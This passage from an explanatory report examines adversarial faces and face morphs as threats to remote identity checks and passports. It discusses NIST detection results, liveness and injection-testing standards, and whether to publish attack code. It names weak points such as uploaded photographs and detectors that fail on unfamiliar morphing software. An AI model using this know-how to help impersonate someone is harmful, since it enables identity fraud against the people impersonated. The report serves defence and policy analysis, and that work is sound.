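None of the cases above is a confirmed use of an adversarial face. The suspected morphs in Australia come closest, but a blend of two faces can match both people without any adversarial optimisation. At a 2022 workshop, specialists discussed combining deepfakes with adversarial attacks as a possible threat to remote checks, according to Biometric Update's *Workshop showcases EU progress on remote identity proofing but fragmentation persists*.

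### What the absence of confirmed cases means

A successful adversarial face would leave an ordinary-looking selfie and a record of a match. An investigator who later noticed that the selfie and the portrait showed different people might blame a normal recognition error. To identify the cause, someone would have to suspect an adversarial edit and test for it.

Suppose that each such fraud had a 1% chance of being discovered, correctly identified and made public. After 100 frauds, there would still be a 37% chance of no public case. After 1,000, that chance would be below 0.01%. If each fraud had only a 0.1% chance of exposure, there would be a 37% chance of no public case even after 1,000 frauds. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against widespread use but little evidence against occasional use.

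Fraudsters also have reasons to use methods other than adversarial faces. A face swap can fool human reviewers, and FinCEN's cases suggest that generated pictures have passed some checks without needing to attack the recogniser.

Services could look for adversarial faces by running old matches through a second, unrelated recogniser. These faces often fail to fool recognisers they weren't made to fool, so an unusual number of clear disagreements between the two would be worth investigating. Some disagreements would be ordinary errors, and rules on deleting biometric data would limit how far back a service could look. But a large search that found nothing would be much better evidence that such attacks are rare than the present lack of reports.

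### Face morphs in identity documents

A morph combines two faces into one picture that can match both people. If an authority prints the morph in a passport, either person may be able to use an otherwise genuine document. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that this threat arises where applicants can submit their own photographs. A digital file may then enter the system without coming from a trusted camera.

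An adversarial photograph could exploit the same weakness, but it would look like only one of the two people. The other person might pass an automatic gate and then be stopped by an officer. A morph of two people of similar age, sex and ethnicity is more useful because it can also fool the officer.

Diffusion models can also make morphs. Ngan and Grother show one made with a diffusion autoencoder, the type of model that DiffProtect uses. Another comes from Greedy-DiM, a 2024 method that steers the denoising with identity scores. This makes its morphs similar to adversarial faces, because both methods search for a picture that gets the desired result from a recogniser, although they aim for different appearances.

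NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures how often both people match a morph when the recogniser's FAR is 0.01%, the same limit that applies to remote checks. High general accuracy offers little protection against morphs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading developers' recognisers miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but are almost as vulnerable to morphs. CITeR, a US research centre for identification technology, reports that both people matched in 100% of the data studied for one morphing method from Clarkson University.

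Software can look for morphs in two ways. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph for traces of editing. A differential detector compares it with a trusted photograph of the person, such as one taken at a border gate.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. Printing and scanning made detection even harder, and most detectors then classified even genuine scans as morphs.

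According to NIST, by 2025 the best single-image detectors could catch as many as 100% of morphs at the same false-alarm rate if they had been trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. With unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90%.

NIST has since added two diffusion-based morphing methods to its tests. In May 2026, Biometric Update reported that a leading differential detector would catch roughly 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The article gives no separate rate for diffusion-made morphs, so readers can't tell from the 72% figure whether those are harder to detect than other morphs.

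Even that performance would create a lot of work for a passport office. If 100 of 100,000 applications contained a morph, the detector would catch 72 and also flag 999 genuine photographs, so only about 7% of flagged pictures would be morphs. This is one reason Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

A morph detector would not necessarily catch an adversarial photograph either. A single-image detector may not pick up the traces that the editing leaves. Differential detectors usually build on face recognition, so an edit that defeats a recogniser might defeat them too. Ngan and Grother consider prevention, such as having a trusted attendant take the photograph, one of the most effective defences. An attendant would keep out both morphs and adversarial files.

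They also say that nobody knows how common morphs are, because measuring this requires detection tools. The known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. The same problem applies to adversarial faces, and the tools for detecting them are even less developed.

### What the liveness and injection standards test

The main standard for liveness testing is ISO/IEC 30107-3, and NIST requires the 2023 edition. Testers present fake faces to the sensor and record how often the system accepts them. They also test real people, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack but be unusable. They report results separately for each type of fake, because a good average could hide one kind of mask that nearly always works.

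To be 95% confident that a system accepts fewer than 7% of a given kind of attack, a laboratory would need about 42 independent attempts, all unsuccessful. That result would apply only to the kind of attack tested. It would not show how well the system resists video inserted after the camera, since ISO/IEC 30107 deals with attacks presented to the sensor.

CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from 2024, addresses that gap with a method for evaluating defences against injected biometric data. Work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, followed. The European specification distinguishes the means of injection from the false picture or video being injected, such as an adversarial face. A control that reliably blocks the means of injection would stop an adversarial face however well it fooled the recogniser.

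NIST requires services to test their forgery detectors on both genuine and manipulated media and to document how many fakes the detectors miss. It sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't specifically require adversarial faces in the test set. A detector could therefore do well on face swaps without being tested on adversarial faces.

Official bodies don't assume that these controls are sufficient either. NIST says that liveness checks make injection attacks harder but can't stop all of them. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, describe remaining gaps in video-based checks and say that national electronic identity systems must always be considered for enrolling people in the EU's digital identity wallet. An electronic identity card can prove possession of a cryptographic key, and an altered face can't imitate that proof.

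### Whether to publish attacks

Defenders need examples of attacks to test and train their systems. Such examples can help a lot with morphs, because single-image detectors do far worse on morphs made with unfamiliar software. Shapira and colleagues developed their attack partly because existing ones were too slow for training hardened recognisers. Public code also let Parlayıcı and colleagues find errors in how earlier papers measured success.

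However, defenders can benefit from an attack without everyone having the code. NIST tests morph detectors on both public morphing methods and methods it keeps from developers. The hidden methods show whether a detector works on new kinds of morphs, and publishing them would spoil the test.

Ready-made code also reduces the skill an attacker needs. FinCEN notes that users can modify open-source AI tools and may be able to remove their safeguards. Morphing already requires little expertise and is available in phone apps. An adversarial attack on a recogniser whose inner workings are hidden is harder to carry out, but a well-packaged program could make it easier.

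A paper's stated purpose is a poor guide to how its method could be misused. ADV-TGD makes one person's photograph match another chosen person, which is also what an identity thief would want. Ahmadieh and Karimian present it as a response to privacy concerns and mention identity theft among the harms of face recognition. Privacy tools that need no target, or that use a computer-generated face as the target, carry less of this risk.

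Publishing most of this research currently seems to add little risk, because fraudsters already have face swaps and the laboratory attacks don't address the other layers of an identity check. The case for releasing code is weaker when it lets someone impersonate a chosen person on a commercial service, especially if customers of that service accept uploaded photographs. In that case, researchers could warn the provider first, so that it can change its recogniser or require live capture before the details become public. They could then publish the success rates and the cause of the weakness, and share the code with people who test defences.
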